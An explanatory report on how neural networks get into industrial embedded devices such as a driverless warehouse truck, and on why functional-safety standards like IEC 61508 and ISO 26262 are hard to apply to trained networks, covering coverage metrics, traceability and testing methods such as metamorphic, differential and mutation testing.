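# Testing and debugging deep-learning software in industrial embedded systems

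## How a neural network gets into an industrial device, and how such devices are normally checked

An embedded system is a computer built into a machine, with fixed limits on memory, power and response time. Embedded systems control cranes, welding robots and forklift trucks. For most of their history, people wrote all of their software by hand, but some now also run neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples. Testing this software means looking for wrong behaviour before anyone's safety depends on it, and debugging means finding and removing the cause of that behaviour.

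In an invented example, a driverless truck carries pallets between a warehouse and a production line at up to 1.5 metres per second, in aisles it shares with people on foot. A camera at the front takes ten pictures a second. A neural network turns each picture into a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a person in the truck's path. When the score passes 0.6, a few lines of ordinary code send a stop request to the motor controller, which brakes the truck. The network and the code that feeds it pictures and uses its scores make up the truck's deep-learning component.

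*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an unfenced two-armed robot that soldered cables on a South Korean motor production line. A neural network used readings from a 3D laser scanner to predict which parts of the surrounding space were occupied. The robot stopped if the predicted occupancy of an inner zone exceeded 0.1%, and slowed to 70% of normal speed if only an outer zone exceeded that limit. It ran this way for 5 hours and 10 minutes while workers came and went with parts. Kim and colleagues call this monitoring system a research prototype and did not seek certification for it.

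### From a requirement to a released product

The truck's developers first write down its operating domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, including places, light, weather, people and speeds. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, already defines normal climatic conditions. *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, lists these as 5 °C at the coldest indoors, 40 °C for up to an hour, and an altitude of 2,000 metres. These conditions are relevant to motors and batteries, but for a neural network that processes camera images, the developers also need to specify others, such as glare from an open loading door or a worker kneeling half hidden behind a pallet.

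The same standard's basic requirement is that the truck stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person. TÜV Rheinland point out that the standard does not cover a person who steps sideways into the truck's path. For the invented truck, the requirement limits how late it can detect a person. Its brakes need 0.75 metres to stop it from full speed. Suppose that up to 100 milliseconds pass before the camera takes its next picture, another 100 while the network runs, and another 100 before the brakes take effect. The truck covers 0.45 metres in that time, so it needs 1.2 metres in all to stop. The developers add a margin and require detection at 2 metres.

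Next they collect pictures and label them. Someone drives the truck by hand through the aisles on different days and shifts, and annotators mark every picture that shows a person in the path. Public picture collections are of limited use because the camera's height and angle change what a person looks like. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026), for example, describes how several existing detectors were retrained to detect people from a laser scanner mounted above an industrial workspace, using data recorded and annotated there. Some of the labelling can be automated. Saha, Sandha and Srivastava (2022), in *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware*, review tools that propose labels with the help of another network and flag samples that look mislabelled.

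Training happens on a workstation or in a data centre. For each labelled picture, the training software computes the network's score, compares it with the label, works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes through the data, the scores mostly agree with the labels. The developers then evaluate the network on pictures kept out of training. They count missed people and needless stops, and choose a threshold (0.6 here) that balances the two. Because a single average can hide poor performance at some distances, it helps to break the results down by distance, as the crane researchers did to find the range over which their detectors were usable.

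The trained model is usually too large for the device, so a converter rewrites it in a compact format, commonly replacing floating-point numbers with small integers (quantisation). The model then has to become part of the firmware, the program stored permanently on the device. David, Duke and colleagues (2021) explain in *TensorFlow Lite Micro* how this works in their widely used runtime, the library that executes a network on the chip. Many small chips have no file system from which to load a model, so a tool turns the model file into a C source file containing one long array of numbers, and the compiler builds it into the firmware.

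When the device starts, the application gives the runtime the model, a list of the mathematical operations the model uses, and a fixed block of memory called an arena. The runtime reserves memory only at this point, so a shortage shows up at start-up rather than while the device is working in an aisle. For each picture, the application copies the pixels into the input area and calls the runtime, which runs the operations in order. The application then reads the score.

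Ordinary code surrounds that call. One part fetches the picture from the camera and resizes it, and another compares the score with the threshold and sends the stop request. Developers connect the software to the real camera and motor controller and try it on the truck. They then release the product with frozen weights, so every truck runs the same network until the manufacturer issues an update. Freezing the weights is optional, and the workflow that Saha and colleagues describe includes occasional retraining on the device to follow changes in the incoming data.

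Such changes are called distribution shift, a difference between the inputs that a network meets in use and those on which its developers trained and tested it. If the factory buys new orange overalls, or moves the truck to a hall with a glossy floor, the pictures change even though the software has not. Kim and colleagues met a version of this problem during development. Their first learned controllers failed to guide the cable or the soldering iron to its hole when a motor was in a configuration missing from the initial training data. They fixed this by adding only 5 demonstrations to the 180 for cable insertion, and 14 to the 36 for soldering, which also had to correct a second fault, a failure to recognise when the task was complete.

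### Memory and time on the device

The chip limits how large the network can be. A microcontroller, which puts processor, memory and storage on one cheap chip, has 2 to 1,024 kilobytes of working memory and 32 to 2,048 kilobytes of storage, and draws 0.1 to 0.3 watts, according to figures collected by Saha and colleagues. In *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025) give typical clock speeds of 40 to 400 megahertz and note that machine-learning systems on these chips often fit into 64 to 256 kilobytes. For a larger embedded processor, the kind found in a phone, Saha and colleagues list 4 gigabytes of memory, about four thousand times as much as the largest microcontroller in their range, with 64 gigabytes of storage and a power draw of 8 watts.

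Timing is harder to determine from a data sheet. David and colleagues ran a person-detection network, which reports only whether a picture contains a person, on a 96-megahertz microcontroller with 1 megabyte of storage and 0.38 megabytes of memory. Processing one picture took 19.0 million clock cycles (about 198 milliseconds) with plain, readable versions of the mathematical routines, and 4.9 million cycles (about 51 milliseconds) with versions optimised by the chip designer Arm. The invented truck has a deadline of 100 milliseconds, so the choice of library alone would determine whether it meets that deadline.

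The truck could run a bigger network on sharper pictures with the larger processor, perhaps one that also marks where the person stands. The 100 milliseconds would not change, since they depend on the truck's speed and brakes.

### The same truck with hand-written software

Suppose the truck has a laser scanner instead of a camera. The scanner measures the distance to anything in the truck's path, and a hand-written program decides when to stop. Engineers have an established way to develop and check such a program, using terms that come largely from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software.

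Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system acting correctly and in time. The IEC's introduction to its standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), gives the example of an electric motor. A sensor that switches the motor off before it overheats is functional safety, but insulation that withstands the heat is not, even though it protects against the same hazard. Similarly, the truck's braking for a person is functional safety, but foam padding on its front is not.

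A safety function is an action that keeps the risk from a specific hazard tolerable. Two analyses define it, which IEC illustrate with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis determines what the function must do. It might show that the brake must act before the cover has lifted more than 5 millimetres, and that the blade must stop within a second. The risk assessment determines how dependable the function must be, based on how bad an injury would be and how often someone lifts the cover. IEC 61508 grades dependability by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A higher level means a lower tolerated likelihood of dangerous failure and stricter engineering. Machine builders often use a parallel scale of performance levels from a to e. TÜV Rheinland report that ISO 3691-4 requires level d for a driverless truck's person detection and brake control.

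Engineers deal with random hardware failures and systematic failures differently. Random hardware failures happen when parts degrade, such as when a relay wears out or a connector corrodes. The boundary between the two kinds is not entirely clear. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, called the official definition incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that change a bit in memory. A systematic fault is a mistake made during specification, design or, for a network, training. Every device of the same design has the fault and fails whenever the triggering conditions arise, so replacing a part with an identical one does not help. According to the official vocabulary, Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), such a failure can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating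 procedures or something similar. Software does not wear out, so its own faults are systematic.

Development usually follows the V-model. The left arm of the V runs down from hazard analysis through requirements and design to code. The right arm runs back up through tests of growing scope, and each stage on the left has a matching test stage on the right. Tightly controlled projects, including safety-critical ones, use this model (Sommerville, 2008, *The V-model of software development*). For the truck, one requirement might read: "When the truck moves faster than 0.3 metres per second and the scanner measures an object nearer than 2.0 metres in the path, the controller shall send a stop request within 100 milliseconds." A designer assigns this requirement to a module, a programmer writes the module, and a colleague reviews the code line by line against the design.

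The right arm begins with unit tests, which exercise one module alone. The tester checks that a reading of 1.99 metres or a missing reading triggers a stop request, and that a reading of 2.00 metres does not. An assessor's checklist for the software part of IEC 61508, from the conformity scheme CASS (2023), requires more thorough testing at higher SILs. From SIL 2 the tests have to execute every statement in the program, and from SIL 3 also every branch, meaning both outcomes of every decision. Integration tests then combine the modules with one another and with the hardware. The checklist lists separate steps for loading the software onto its actual chip, connecting the sensors and actuators, and attaching the whole to the machine "or a simulation of its interfaces". Testing with the simulation is usually called hardware-in-the-loop testing. The real controller sits on a bench, wired to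 a computer that imitates the scanner and the motor, and the tester can send a simulated person into the aisle a thousand times, or cut the scanner's signal halfway through, without risk to anyone.

Verification checks that each product of development meets its requirements, and validation checks that the finished system does what its users and its safety need. Lecture slides from the University of Bremen describe this as the difference between building the system right and building the right system. The unit test at 1.99 metres is verification, while driving the finished truck towards a test dummy is validation. The dummy test could show that 2.0 metres was the wrong distance on a wet floor, even though every module met that requirement. The current edition of the truck standard, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), has a separate clause for tests of person detection.

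Traceability, a record of links between requirements, design, code and tests, connects the two arms. *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024), a University of Edinburgh lecture, describes tracing in both directions. Forward tracing checks that later stages deal with every requirement. Backward tracing checks that each piece of the implementation serves a requirement, since unjustified pieces only add complexity. An assessor can start from the comparison with 2.0 in the truck's code and trace it back to the collision hazard or across to the three unit tests.

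These checks are not exhaustive. IEC acknowledges that programmable systems are usually too complex for anyone to test all possible behaviour, so the standard relies heavily on a disciplined process. CASS treats even a change in the compiler's optimisation settings as a significant software modification, subject to the same procedures as any other.

### Debugging a line of code

Suppose that one of these scanner trucks brakes too late and bumps a parked trolley. According to the log, it had just left its charging station. An engineer repeats the sequence (dock, undock, drive at full speed towards a cardboard box) and the truck brakes late again. Reproducing the failure comes first because it gives the engineer something to examine. It also provides a way to confirm later that the repair worked, as teaching material from the University of Washington explains. The engineer then simplifies the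 failing case and finds that the fault depends on docking, not on the load or the aisle. The variable that holds the stopping limit is at 0.5 metres, a value meant for approaching the charger slowly. The code sets this value when the truck docks but never changes it back. The engineer adds the missing line, repeats the failing run, and adds a test to catch the fault if it returns.

Before releasing the new version, the team writes an impact analysis listing the modules, documents and tests the change affects. CASS then expects the team to recheck the changed and affected modules and the complete system.

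Real debugging is less orderly than this. In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) observed twelve professional developers on 17 tasks in their own code and found four steps: reproduce the bug, build a mental model of the relevant code, develop a fix, and validate it. Building the mental model took the most work. Developers usually started from vague suspicions rather than precise hypotheses, and learned just enough about the code to repair it. The longest task, a deadlock in an operating-system kernel of more than a million lines, took 2 hours and 25 minutes, and the developer reported knowing less than 5% of that code. Most of the other participants worked on web applications, so the study is only indirect evidence about machine controllers. But the method it describes, following a program's steps forwards or backwards to find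 where it goes wrong, is general.

For the scanner truck, a person decided that it should stop at 2.0 metres, recorded that as a requirement, and wrote a line of code to implement it. An engineer can also review the camera truck's code line by line, but the part that runs the network consists of general routines that multiply and add. David and colleagues use the same runtime to detect people and to recognise the spoken phrase "OK Google". The execution code stays fixed, and the model data determine which operations it performs and with which numbers. For a small person detector, those data are some hundreds of thousands of weights. No engineer chose these weights, and no requirement mentions them. The training procedure calculated them from labelled pictures, so no line of code expresses how the truck behaves towards people.

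## What safety standards require of software, and which requirements a trained network cannot meet

For the truck's hardware, a safety integrity level (SIL) sets a numerical limit on dangerous failures, and engineers calculate from component data whether a design stays within it. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university course text, gives the example of a gas-detection function at SIL 2, which must fail less than once in every hundred times that gas is present. Software, whose own faults are all systematic, has no such limit. Instead, the software part of the standard, IEC 61508-3 (second edition, 2010), controls how people write and check the program.

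The control works through tables that grade each technique at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, or not recommended, or make no recommendation. For example, in a table of programming languages that IEC published in 2000, in a companion volume to the first edition, plain C is recommended at SIL 1, has no recommendation at SIL 2, and is not recommended at SIL 3 and 4. C restricted to a safer subset, with a coding standard and static analysis tools, is highly recommended at all four levels.

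Higher SILs also require more convincing evidence. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), the assessors' checklist from the CASS scheme, quotes an informal scale from the standard. At SIL 1 and 2, evidence may rely on judgement, such as an experienced tester's choice of test cases. SIL 3 requires objective acceptance criteria where they are available, such as a coverage figure. SIL 4 requires the highest rigour available, which can mean a formal proof. A developer may use a technique outside the standard's tables if the assessor agrees that it suits the purpose and the SIL.

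Several industries have safety standards that set levels of rigour according to the harm a failure could do. ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 cover the control systems of machinery, ISO 26262 covers cars, EN 50716 covers railways and DO-178C covers aircraft. The names of the levels differ (cars have automotive SILs from A to D). Much of the research on neural networks and safety standards concerns ISO 26262, which is derived from IEC 61508.

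All of this assumes that careful work removes nearly all faults. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that a learned component has an error rate that developers can only estimate statistically, and that they have to assume the component will periodically fail. Suppose the camera truck's network misses the person in one test picture out of 500. There may be no mistake for a reviewer to find, and a standard without failure rates for software gives no way to judge whether one in 500 is acceptable. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023), an engineer complains that ISO 26262 gives guidance on how many hardware faults per hour are tolerable but takes "a completely process oriented approach" to software.

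### Requirements and traceability

Before anyone writes code, the developers have to specify what the software must do, in enough detail for a tester to check each requirement. Lundteigen's examples include shutting down a reactor within 500 milliseconds of high pressure, and going to a defined safe state when the pressure signal is invalid. A specification should cover cases like the second, because a programmer who has thought only about valid readings will leave the machine's response to a broken sensor undefined.

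The corresponding requirement for the camera truck is to detect every person within 2 metres. Nobody can make it complete in the same way, because that would mean stating what every person looks like in pixels, including someone in a wheelchair or half hidden behind a pallet. The training pictures replace that definition, but they are necessarily incomplete. Salay and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to specify how to recognise a category such as "pedestrian" by rules alone, since people seem to learn such categories partly from examples. They conclude that the standard should relax its demand for completeness for tasks that depend on perception, and keep it for everything that engineers can specify fully.

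Developers can still write partial requirements for a trained network. Salay and colleagues suggest, for example, a maximum height of 9 feet for a pedestrian, which developers can use to reject false detections. Requirements can also cover the data. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a reprint of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives an example from road vehicles in which two annotators independently mark the lane boundaries in every image, pixel by pixel, and a third repeats the work on a random 10% of the images.

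Rules about what the pictures should contain are harder to write than a labelling rule like that one, which a tester can check. Heyn and colleagues interviewed ten people, including two academic researchers, about machine learning in critical systems. The five companies ranged from a carmaker to a manufacturer of industrial cameras. Six interviewees described a lack of requirements for the variety of the data, or of criteria for when a data set is complete. One asked how much of the data should be collected in darkness, rain or snow. Another had agreed to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and did not know what that meant. The sample is small and mostly automotive, but the camera truck's developers would face the same problem with a requirement for "varied lighting", which could mean two lamps or two hundred combinations of lamps, daylight and shadow.

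Traceability, which should expose missing and unjustified code, depends on these requirements. A network has no equivalent of the scanner truck's comparison with 2.0. Each weight affects how the network processes many different pictures, so no particular group of weights implements the requirement about kneeling people.

Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, proposed linking individual neurons to the features that activate them. A neuron is a unit that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function. In their case study of a network that suggested lane changes on a motorway, they found that existing techniques could only partly explain the network this way.

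Developers can still create a useful, coarser trail by linking the hazard to a detection requirement, the requirement to a data specification, and the specification to the pictures, the trained model file and the test results. An assessor could then see that 400 pictures of kneeling workers are in the data set because of a requirement about kneeling workers. The trail would not show that the network learned to recognise kneeling workers from those pictures. It would also not reveal unwanted behaviour, such as a network that might have learned to respond more to high-visibility jackets than to the people wearing them. Backward tracing could not flag this behaviour because no specific line of code implements it.

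### Modules, coding rules and reviews

The IEC advises dividing a program into modules that are "small comprehensible parts". Each should have a single well-defined task, a documented interface, one entry and one exit, and typically no more than two to four screens of code. This limits how much a reviewer has to understand at once and keeps a mistake in one part from spreading unnoticed.

Salay and colleagues regard a network's layers, which look like modules in a diagram, as closer to a general-purpose machine on which training installs the actual function. Even if researchers identify parts of a trained network that do distinct jobs, retraining on slightly different data can change those parts arbitrarily. TR 5469 suggests replacing the limit on lines of code with limits on the number of neurons, connections or layers. Such limits help with memory and running time but do less for comprehension,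 because a person detector with 50,000 weights is hardly easier to read than one with 500,000.

Modularity works better at the level of the whole system. Salay and colleagues recommend using machine learning only for individual components, and advise against "end-to-end" designs, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. The camera truck uses machine learning for only one component, a network that scores the presence of a person. Separate pieces of ordinary code apply the threshold, request the stop and control the braking, and engineers can specify and test these in the usual way.

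Coding rules ban or restrict constructions that cause mistakes or make a program hard to analyse, such as unchecked pointers, unlimited recursion and memory allocation during operation. Static analysis tools check the code without running it and report violations of these rules, as well as faults such as reading beyond the end of an array. Both are effective on the code around the network. The network itself reaches the compiler as one long array of constants. This array complies with every rule even if the annotators swapped the labels "person" and "no person" before training, so neither the rules nor the tools can detect such an error.

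Some rules have no counterpart in a network. ISO 26262 discourages using the same variable name for several purposes, but a network's weights have no names. Salay and colleagues propose writing rules in terms of their purpose. The naming rule exists to prevent confusion that could hide a bug, so a standard could require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques, with the specific techniques depending on the technology. They do not show that networks have a technique that prevents such confusion as well as good naming does in code.

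Code review has a similar problem. A second programmer often notices what the first one overlooked, such as the missing line in the scanner truck's docking code, but reading through several hundred thousand weights would not reveal such mistakes. Reviewers can instead examine what people decided, including the choice of pictures, the labels and the training script, as well as the pictures that the network got wrong. TR 5469 recommends a structured version of this, a failure modes and effects analysis of the training process, in which the team asks how each step could introduce a bias or a limitation. In the camera truck's case, the team might notice that all the night-shift pictures came from one well-lit aisle.

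### Structural coverage and MC/DC

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, and is meant as a check on the tests. If tests derived from the requirements never execute some part of the code, either a test is missing or the code serves no requirement. The technique tables in the second edition of IEC 61508-3 list four degrees of coverage, each at 100%: entry points, statements, branches, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The standard highly recommends MC/DC at SIL 4, and DO-178C requires it for the most critical aircraft software.

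A decision is a point where the program chooses between two paths, and a condition is one of the yes-or-no questions on which the choice depends. For MC/DC, every decision must come out both ways, every condition must take both values, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own while the others stay fixed. The scanner truck's requirement has two conditions, a speed above 0.3 metres per second and an object nearer than 2.0 metres. Three tests are enough:

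| Test | Speed above 0.3 m/s | Object nearer than 2.0 m | Stop request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in speed but have different outcomes, so speed alone can change the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for distance. Suppose the programmer wrote "or" where the requirement has "and". Branch coverage needs only one test with a stop request and one without, so test 1 and a slow truck in an empty aisle would be enough. The faulty program passes both of these tests but fails tests 2 and 3, because it wrongly sends a stop request in each.

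In a dense layer of a neural network, every neuron receives every input. Each neuron computes y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x values are the inputs, the w values are the neuron's weights, b is a constant, and f is the activation function. Training sets the weights and b. A layer with 64 inputs and 32 neurons has 2,048 weights, but its code is a few lines long. An outer loop goes through the 32 neurons, an inner loop multiplies each of the 64 inputs by its weight and adds the results, and a final line applies f.

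Any picture makes both loops run to the end, so one picture of an empty aisle executes every statement. If f is the common ReLU function, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, the code may contain one "if". Some of the 32 sums will normally be positive and others negative, so the same picture also takes both branches. The tester can report 100% statement and branch coverage after testing one picture with no person in it, and would normally get the same result with random weights.

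Code coverage arguably measures the wrong thing, since the weights determine the network's behaviour and the loops reuse the same lines for all of them. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues therefore treated each neuron as its own piece of program. A neuron with a smooth activation function contains no "if", so one test case satisfies MC/DC for the entire network. With ReLU, every neuron contains an "if", and the number of on-off patterns doubles with each additional neuron. A layer of 32 neurons has about 4.3 billion patterns, and a network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe satisfying MC/DC as trivial for the smooth function tanh and intractable for ReLU.

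The exponential number in the claim about ReLU applies to covering every combination of decisions, which MC/DC, as defined above, does not require. A ReLU neuron contains one decision with one condition, so the tests would only have to switch each neuron on at least once and off at least once. For 100 neurons that makes 200 targets, and one picture can meet many of them. Even this can be hard, because finding a picture that switches a particular neuron deep in the network may require a long search, and for some neurons no such picture exists.

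The 2018 paper also contains a more basic argument, which holds however one counts. In a hand-written program, a condition such as "nearer than 2.0 metres" represents a situation that somebody thought about, so tests that cover the conditions also cover those situations. Neurons acquire their roles during training, and nobody can prescribe what they stand for, so a tester who has switched every neuron on and off does not know which situations the tests have covered. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka prefer to count the situations directly, using a list of operating conditions such as weather and partly hidden pedestrians. Other researchers have invented coverage measures for the neurons themselves.

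### Impact analysis after a change

An impact analysis should identify the side effects of a change. It also saves work, because the evidence for unaffected modules remains valid. When the engineer repaired the scanner truck's docking code, the module that reads the scanner did not change, so its unit tests and their results still applied.

If the camera truck's developers add 300 pictures of workers in the new orange overalls and retrain the network, nearly every weight changes. The truck will probably detect workers in orange overalls better, but it may now miss a person in grey whom it detected before, and no analysis of dependencies can rule this out. Salay and colleagues note that even training on the same data can produce a different network, because many sets of weights perform similarly overall. These sets can have very different values, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of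 an earlier safety assessment.

In their lane-change study, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues trained networks of different widths on the same data, then calculated the highest sideways speed each could suggest towards a lane occupied by another vehicle. For the five networks where the calculation succeeded, the results ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second and did not rise or fall steadily with width. Identical training data therefore do not guarantee similar behaviour in the most dangerous situation. The experiment does not measure the effect of ordinary retraining, because changing the width is a bigger change than adding a few pictures.

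In practice the network has to count as a single module. Any retraining invalidates all its test evidence, so the team repeats every test, even those for situations unrelated to the new pictures. According to TR 5469, developers can define in advance which events, such as a detected anomaly, will trigger a change and which checks will follow. The test evidence for the code around the network remains valid as long as the interface stays the same.

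### The entry on artificial intelligence

The second edition of IEC 61508-3 mentions artificial intelligence in its table of software architecture techniques. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, summarises the entry as advising against AI at any level above SIL 1 and making no recommendation either way at SIL 1. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) likewise describes the standard as inapplicable to neural networks because it does not recommend AI.

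The entry's title, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", is narrower. The entry is listed among methods for handling faults while a system is running, such as retrying an operation or returning to an earlier state. IEC's 2000 description covers AI systems that forecast and correct faults, using rules that developers might derive directly from the specification. One of its two references is a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by people. The description also refers to a warning in the entry on error-correcting codes that a safety-related system should normally discard faulty data instead of trying to repair them.

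The negative grade therefore applies to software that repairs faults automatically, not to a network that looks for people in pictures. Even where the grade applies, a developer may still use a "not recommended" technique after recording the reasons and agreeing them with the assessor. The narrow reading makes little difference for the camera truck, because if the entry does not cover its network, the general rules for software still apply, with all the difficulties described above. According to TR 5469, the entry is under review for future editions.

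### How much of the standards still applies

Salay and colleagues examined the software techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262, in its first edition of 2011. Part 6 specifies 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to individual units and the rest to the architecture. They sorted the 34 into techniques that work unchanged for a learned component, those that need adapting, and those that do not apply. About 40% did not apply, however strongly the standard recommended them. Most of the techniques that worked unchanged treat the component as a closed box, such as testing at boundary values. Fault injection also worked, since a tester can break connections or alter weights at random. The standard helps least at the highest safety levels, where the danger is greatest, because the highly recommended techniques that carried over were mostly ones for the lower levels.

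These counts reflect the judgement of three researchers and give a rule about variable names the same weight as a major test method. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted every requirement in Part 6 to components trained on labelled data and proposed new requirements to fill the gaps. It still described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as in its infancy.

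An annex to TR 5469 covers AI elements that can already comply with existing safety standards. For these elements, it goes through the tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row and marks most rows as applicable. A worked example in the same document places a deep network that detects pedestrians in camera pictures in a different class, for which developers need additional methods. The camera truck's network would presumably belong to that class too.

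Engineers in industry reached similar conclusions. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops with vehicle manufacturers and suppliers in Sweden, and on an online survey of practitioners in summer 2017. The workshops confirmed that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature" of deep networks. Participants agreed that a network had to be robust, but often meant little more by this than "something you can trust". They also asked whether pictures from a car's camera could be used to train a network for a lorry, whose camera sits higher. Anyone writing data requirements for an industrial truck would have to settle the same question. The participants belonged to a joint research project, so the workshops reflect the concerns of one group of companies at the time.

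Zhang and Li searched six digital libraries, selected 83 papers from 2011 to 2018, and compared them with nine properties that IEC 61508-3 expects of software or its tests. One property is completeness, which for module tests means addressing all the requirements of the design specification, according to Analog Devices' *desirable properties of software*. Most of the work concerned completeness, correctness, freedom from built-in faults and fault tolerance, and little concerned repeatability.

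None of the 83 papers focused on a precisely defined test configuration, or on defence against common cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Both gaps matter for an industrial device, because a test result means little if nobody recorded which model file and camera settings produced it, and two networks trained on the same pictures may miss the same person. The review measured where researchers had directed their effort up to 2018 and did not measure how well their methods worked.

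### The part that is ordinary code

The difficulties described so far all concern the trained weights. The inference engine, the program that reads the weights and carries out the calculations, is conventional software, and the standards apply to it in full. Throughout its annex, TR 5469 separates elements that do not depend on the use case, such as mathematical libraries, from the models, which do. Coding rules suit the libraries but are "very difficult" for the models.

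Engineers can write complete requirements for the truck's inference engine. The result of each mathematical operation must match its definition within a stated tolerance. The engine must reject a model that contains an unknown operation and report a shortage of memory at start-up. Reviewers can read the code, and structural coverage is useful again because it shows which branches the tests miss. For example, the routine that slides a small filter across the picture usually needs special handling at the edges. If no test reaches those branches, an undetected mistake there could distort the score whenever a person enters from the side of the frame. The tools that train the network and convert it for the chip need their own justification, which safety engineers call tool qualification.

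A faultless inference engine computes the score that the network's weights produce, and if that score is 0.2 for a kneeling worker, the truck does not brake. Evidence that the engine is correct therefore rules out engine faults as the cause of a missed person, but not problems with the training. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, still called it an open question how developers could verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical applications.

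Companies have often avoided the question by assigning the safety requirement to something other than the network. Borg and colleagues recommended a "safety cage", a simpler conventional mechanism that monitors the system and takes over when it approaches a dangerous state. Heyn and colleagues found that practitioners often relied on monitors of this kind, but one of their interviewees objected that this moved safety from the model to the monitor, when it should come from the combination of the two.

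## Testing a trained network: choosing inputs, judging outputs and measuring coverage

Even if a monitor can take over from the network, the camera truck's developers need to find out which people the network misses. A tester of the scanner truck can derive the correct result of any test from the requirement. For example, a reading of 1.99 metres must trigger a stop request. For a camera picture, the correct answer has to come from something else, which testers call a test oracle. The obvious oracle for a person detector is a human who looks at the picture.

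Testers cannot check a network on every possible image. Even at 96 by 96 pixels, there are 256 to the power of 9,216 possible greyscale images, a number with more than 22,000 digits. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes the ideal requirement as agreement with perfect human perception on every input, but calls it impractical because there are too many inputs and human labels cost too much. Testers therefore rely on substitutes for this requirement.

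### Substitutes for a perfect oracle

The most common substitute is a labelled test set. Suppose annotators collect 2,000 pictures that each show a person in the truck's path, and the tester counts a miss whenever the network's score does not exceed 0.6. The network misses 20 people, all of them among the 40 who are kneeling. The tester reports a detection rate of 99%, although the network misses half of the kneeling people.

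A test set can also resemble the training set too closely, for example when both come from the same week of driving. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that the usual test sets for five networks pushed at most 6.5% of the neurons in any network above their highest output in training. Engineers can learn little from such tests about how a network handles pictures unlike those in training.

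A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should respond when the tester changes the input in a known way. The tester might take a picture with a score of 0.8, darken it by 10%, and expect the score to stay above 0.6. If it drops to 0.4, the tester knows that one of the two answers is wrong without having to label either picture. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving network that steered left on one road image but right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

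Sun and colleagues use a similar rule that starts from labelled inputs. A new input passes if it is close enough to a correctly labelled one and the network gives both the same label. If the labels differ, the new input is an adversarial example, an input that the network gets wrong because of a small change.

A metamorphic test checks only consistency, so a network passes if it misses a kneeling worker in both the original picture and the darkened one. The relation that the test assumes may also be wrong. If the tester shifts a picture sideways, the person may be outside the truck's path, and a lower score is then correct.

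Differential testing compares several networks that do the same job. The truck's developers could train a second person detector with a different architecture and run both on 50,000 unlabelled pictures. If only one network's score passes 0.6 on a picture, one of the networks must be wrong, and a human has to check only the pictures where this happens.

Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore, searches for inputs on which several networks disagree. It starts with an input that all the networks classify alike, such as a picture of a car, and picks one network at random. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the scores, and alters the picture step by step so that the chosen network's score for "car" falls while the other networks' scores stay high. Constraints keep the picture plausible, for instance by allowing only a uniform change in brightness. The search stops when the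 networks disagree. Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks for tasks such as reading digits, steering cars and detecting malware. With 2,000 starting inputs for each network, they found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network.

Agreement between networks is weak evidence that they are correct, since they may all miss the same person. Pei and colleagues also suggest letting the majority decide the correct label, but if two of three detectors miss a kneeling worker, the majority label will be wrong. Disagreements are also hard to find between very similar networks. When the training sets of two digit recognisers differed by a single image out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. Developers could face the same difficulty when they compare the trained network with the version converted for the chip.

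Mutation testing examines the test set instead of the network. Developers deliberately introduce a mistake into training, such as removing every kneeling worker from the training pictures, and run the test set on the resulting network, called a mutant. If the results are clearly worse than the original network's, the test set has "killed" the mutant. If the mutant does just as well, the test set probably contains too few kneeling workers. Because retraining changes a network even without a mistake, developers need to train several copies of both versions before they can attribute a difference to the mistake.

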